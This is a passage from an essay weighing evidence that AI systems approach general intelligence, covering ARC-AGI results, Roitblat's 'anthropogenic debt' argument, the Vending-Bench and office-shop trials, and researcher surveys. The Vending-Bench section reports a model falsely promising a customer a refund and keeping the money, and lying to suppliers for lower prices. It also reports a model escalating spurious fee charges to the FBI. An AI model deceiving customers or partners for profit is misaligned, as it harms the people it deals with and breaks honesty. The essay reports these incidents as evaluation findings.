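When a machine passes a test that was thought to be beyond it, we can conclude either that the gap was smaller than we thought or that the test never measured it. Mitchell's side can always choose the second explanation, and it was right about chess, since Deep Blue's skill was useless outside the game. But this explanation becomes less convincing each time, particularly if the same machine passes many different tests. Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95% on ARC-AGI-2, and learned to play ARC-AGI-3's games. It could also write programs and answer questions about history. If the systems that do best on these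 tests also turn out to be the best at other kinds of work, we would have to reconsider what they were learning.

A list of barriers that engineered systems have overcome is also subject to selection bias, because it leaves out the barriers that remain. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, and a robot using V-JEPA 2 failed to grasp a box three times out of four. These systems' achievements support the engineering view against people who predicted specific failures, but they aren't evidence for or against the strict selection view, which doesn't imply any particular failures.

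### Who does the hard part

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) argues that people deserve most of the credit for what these systems do. Roitblat lists 17 human contributions to a language model, including its training data, its layers and the connections between them, the training task, the choice of problems and the prompt. He lists only one contribution by the machine, which is adjusting the parameters. He compares the machine to a runner who drives almost all of a marathon course and walks across the finish line. He calls what people supply "anthropogenic debt" and thinks a machine must eliminate this debt before it can count as generally intelligent.

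Roitblat's best example is a puzzle about whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are cut off. A computer could try every arrangement, but a person may notice that each domino covers one square of each colour, while the missing corners were the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. The dominoes therefore can't cover the board, and the same observation works on a board of any size. Roitblat thinks current models can repeat insights like this when somebody has published them but can't have one about a problem nobody has solved.

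That prediction looks wrong if OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 is right. The company says the model has solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, and it couldn't have copied proofs that didn't exist. Astra's behaviour in the ARC-AGI-3 games is also hard to describe as only adjusting parameters. When ARC Prize let it run its own code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for fighting guards and then a model of how patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what it saw. Roitblat says a general intelligence would have to create its own representations, and Astra seems to have done so here, although people chose the games and built Astra.

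Much of the list also applies to people. Evolution gave us our layers of neurons, the rules by which they change and much of our wiring. Parents, teachers and employers then supply much of our training data and most of our problems. If a machine gets no credit for anything it received from outside, a physics student shouldn't get much either. Roitblat could answer that humanity as a whole worked out physics without a teacher. That is a fair standard, but almost no individual could meet it.

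He also warns that passing a test doesn't show how anyone passed it. The original ARC puzzles, for instance, might yield to a company that paid people to label enormous numbers of possible patterns, with a model merely reporting their answers. He is right that "a general thinker would pass, and this system passed, so it is a general thinker" is invalid. But a result can be good evidence without being a proof. Suppose that before a test we give a system a 10% chance of being able to learn new games in general. A general learner would pass nine times out of ten, and a system without that ability would pass once in 100 times. After a pass, the probability is:

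(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 91%

If the games had leaked, so that a system without the ability would pass half the time, the same calculation gives only 17%. Passing a test is therefore stronger evidence of an ability when systems without it are less likely to pass. Private games that require exploration are harder to pass without the ability than published puzzles, though a company could still train on thousands of similar games.

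Roitblat, who doesn't side with the selection view, says general intelligence may be achievable but needs inventions that nobody has made and whose timing nobody can predict. His objection is that people currently do the thinking, so it would matter much less if machines could run something for months and decide for themselves what the problems were.

### Running a shop

The closest thing to such a trial has a language model run a small business that can fail. In February 2025 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, published Vending-Bench, a simulation of a vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, finds suppliers by email, orders goods and sets prices. If it can't pay the fee for ten days in a row, the run ends.

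Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, while a person who tried it once ended with $844. But every model failed badly in some runs. In one, the model wrongly assumed that a delivery had arrived, gave up when it couldn't restock and declared the business closed. When its account was still charged the daily fee, the model reported the charges to the FBI as a crime. These failures had no clear connection to when the model's record of events became too long to keep in full, so a larger memory might not have prevented them.

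A harder version followed in November 2025, with a simulated year of trading and suppliers who might cheat. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs thought a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Opus 4.6, which was told to do whatever it took to increase its balance, made some of its money by promising a customer a refund and then keeping the money, and by lying to suppliers to get lower prices.

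Real customers are harder to deal with. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and lost money overall. With newer models and better tools, the shop later made a profit in most weeks. But when *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom that winter, reporters talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation. The machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

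These trials test something the games leave out, since a bad decision in March can still hurt the business in June, and customers have their own reasons to mislead the shopkeeper. But they don't give the model the kind of stake that Bruiger and Di Paolo have in mind. When the shop loses money, Anthropic pays, and the model's weights stay the same. A salaried manager still gets paid when the branch has a bad month, but knows that they can lose the job.

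Profits in the harder simulation rose by nearly half in three months, even though the newer models had no more at stake than their predecessors. This suggests that having nothing at stake was not what made the earlier models bad at business, though it may still limit models somewhere between current profits and $63,000. The reporters' success suggests a weakness that an animal with something to lose might not have, since animals that gave their food to anyone who asked would leave few descendants. Engineers may be able to train this weakness away, or it may keep coming back in new forms.

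### What researchers expect

Many AI researchers doubt that current approaches will be enough to produce AGI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report on the future of AI research. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

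The survey question was only about scaling up current approaches, so this figure doesn't measure doubt that people can build intelligence, although it is sometimes quoted that way. LeCun, Deutsch and Clune could all have answered "very unlikely" without having that doubt. Someone who thinks that only living things can be intelligent would have given the same answer, and the two views can't be distinguished from the survey results.

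The term "current approaches" is also unclear. Companies have changed their methods a good deal but still call their products language models. A respondent who doubted in 2025 that a larger next-word predictor would reach human level might not think the question applied to a system that spends an hour reasoning, writes its own tools and keeps notes. The survey also came out a year before ARC-AGI-3.

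Experts' forecasts depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others what sounds like nearly the same question, with "occupation" in place of "task", and the 50% date was 2116. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a survey the year before. Forecasts that vary this much can't be based on much knowledge of how far away the goal is.

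Researchers can't learn from their mistaken forecasts about human-level machine intelligence as weather forecasters do, because nobody has long experience of watching machines reach it. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said that machines would handle the whole range of problems people do "in a visible future", and that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The chess prediction took nearly 40 years to come true. Researchers have also been too pessimistic. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, its designers expected that even machines able to finish its games would need far more actions than people, but that expectation held for less than six months.
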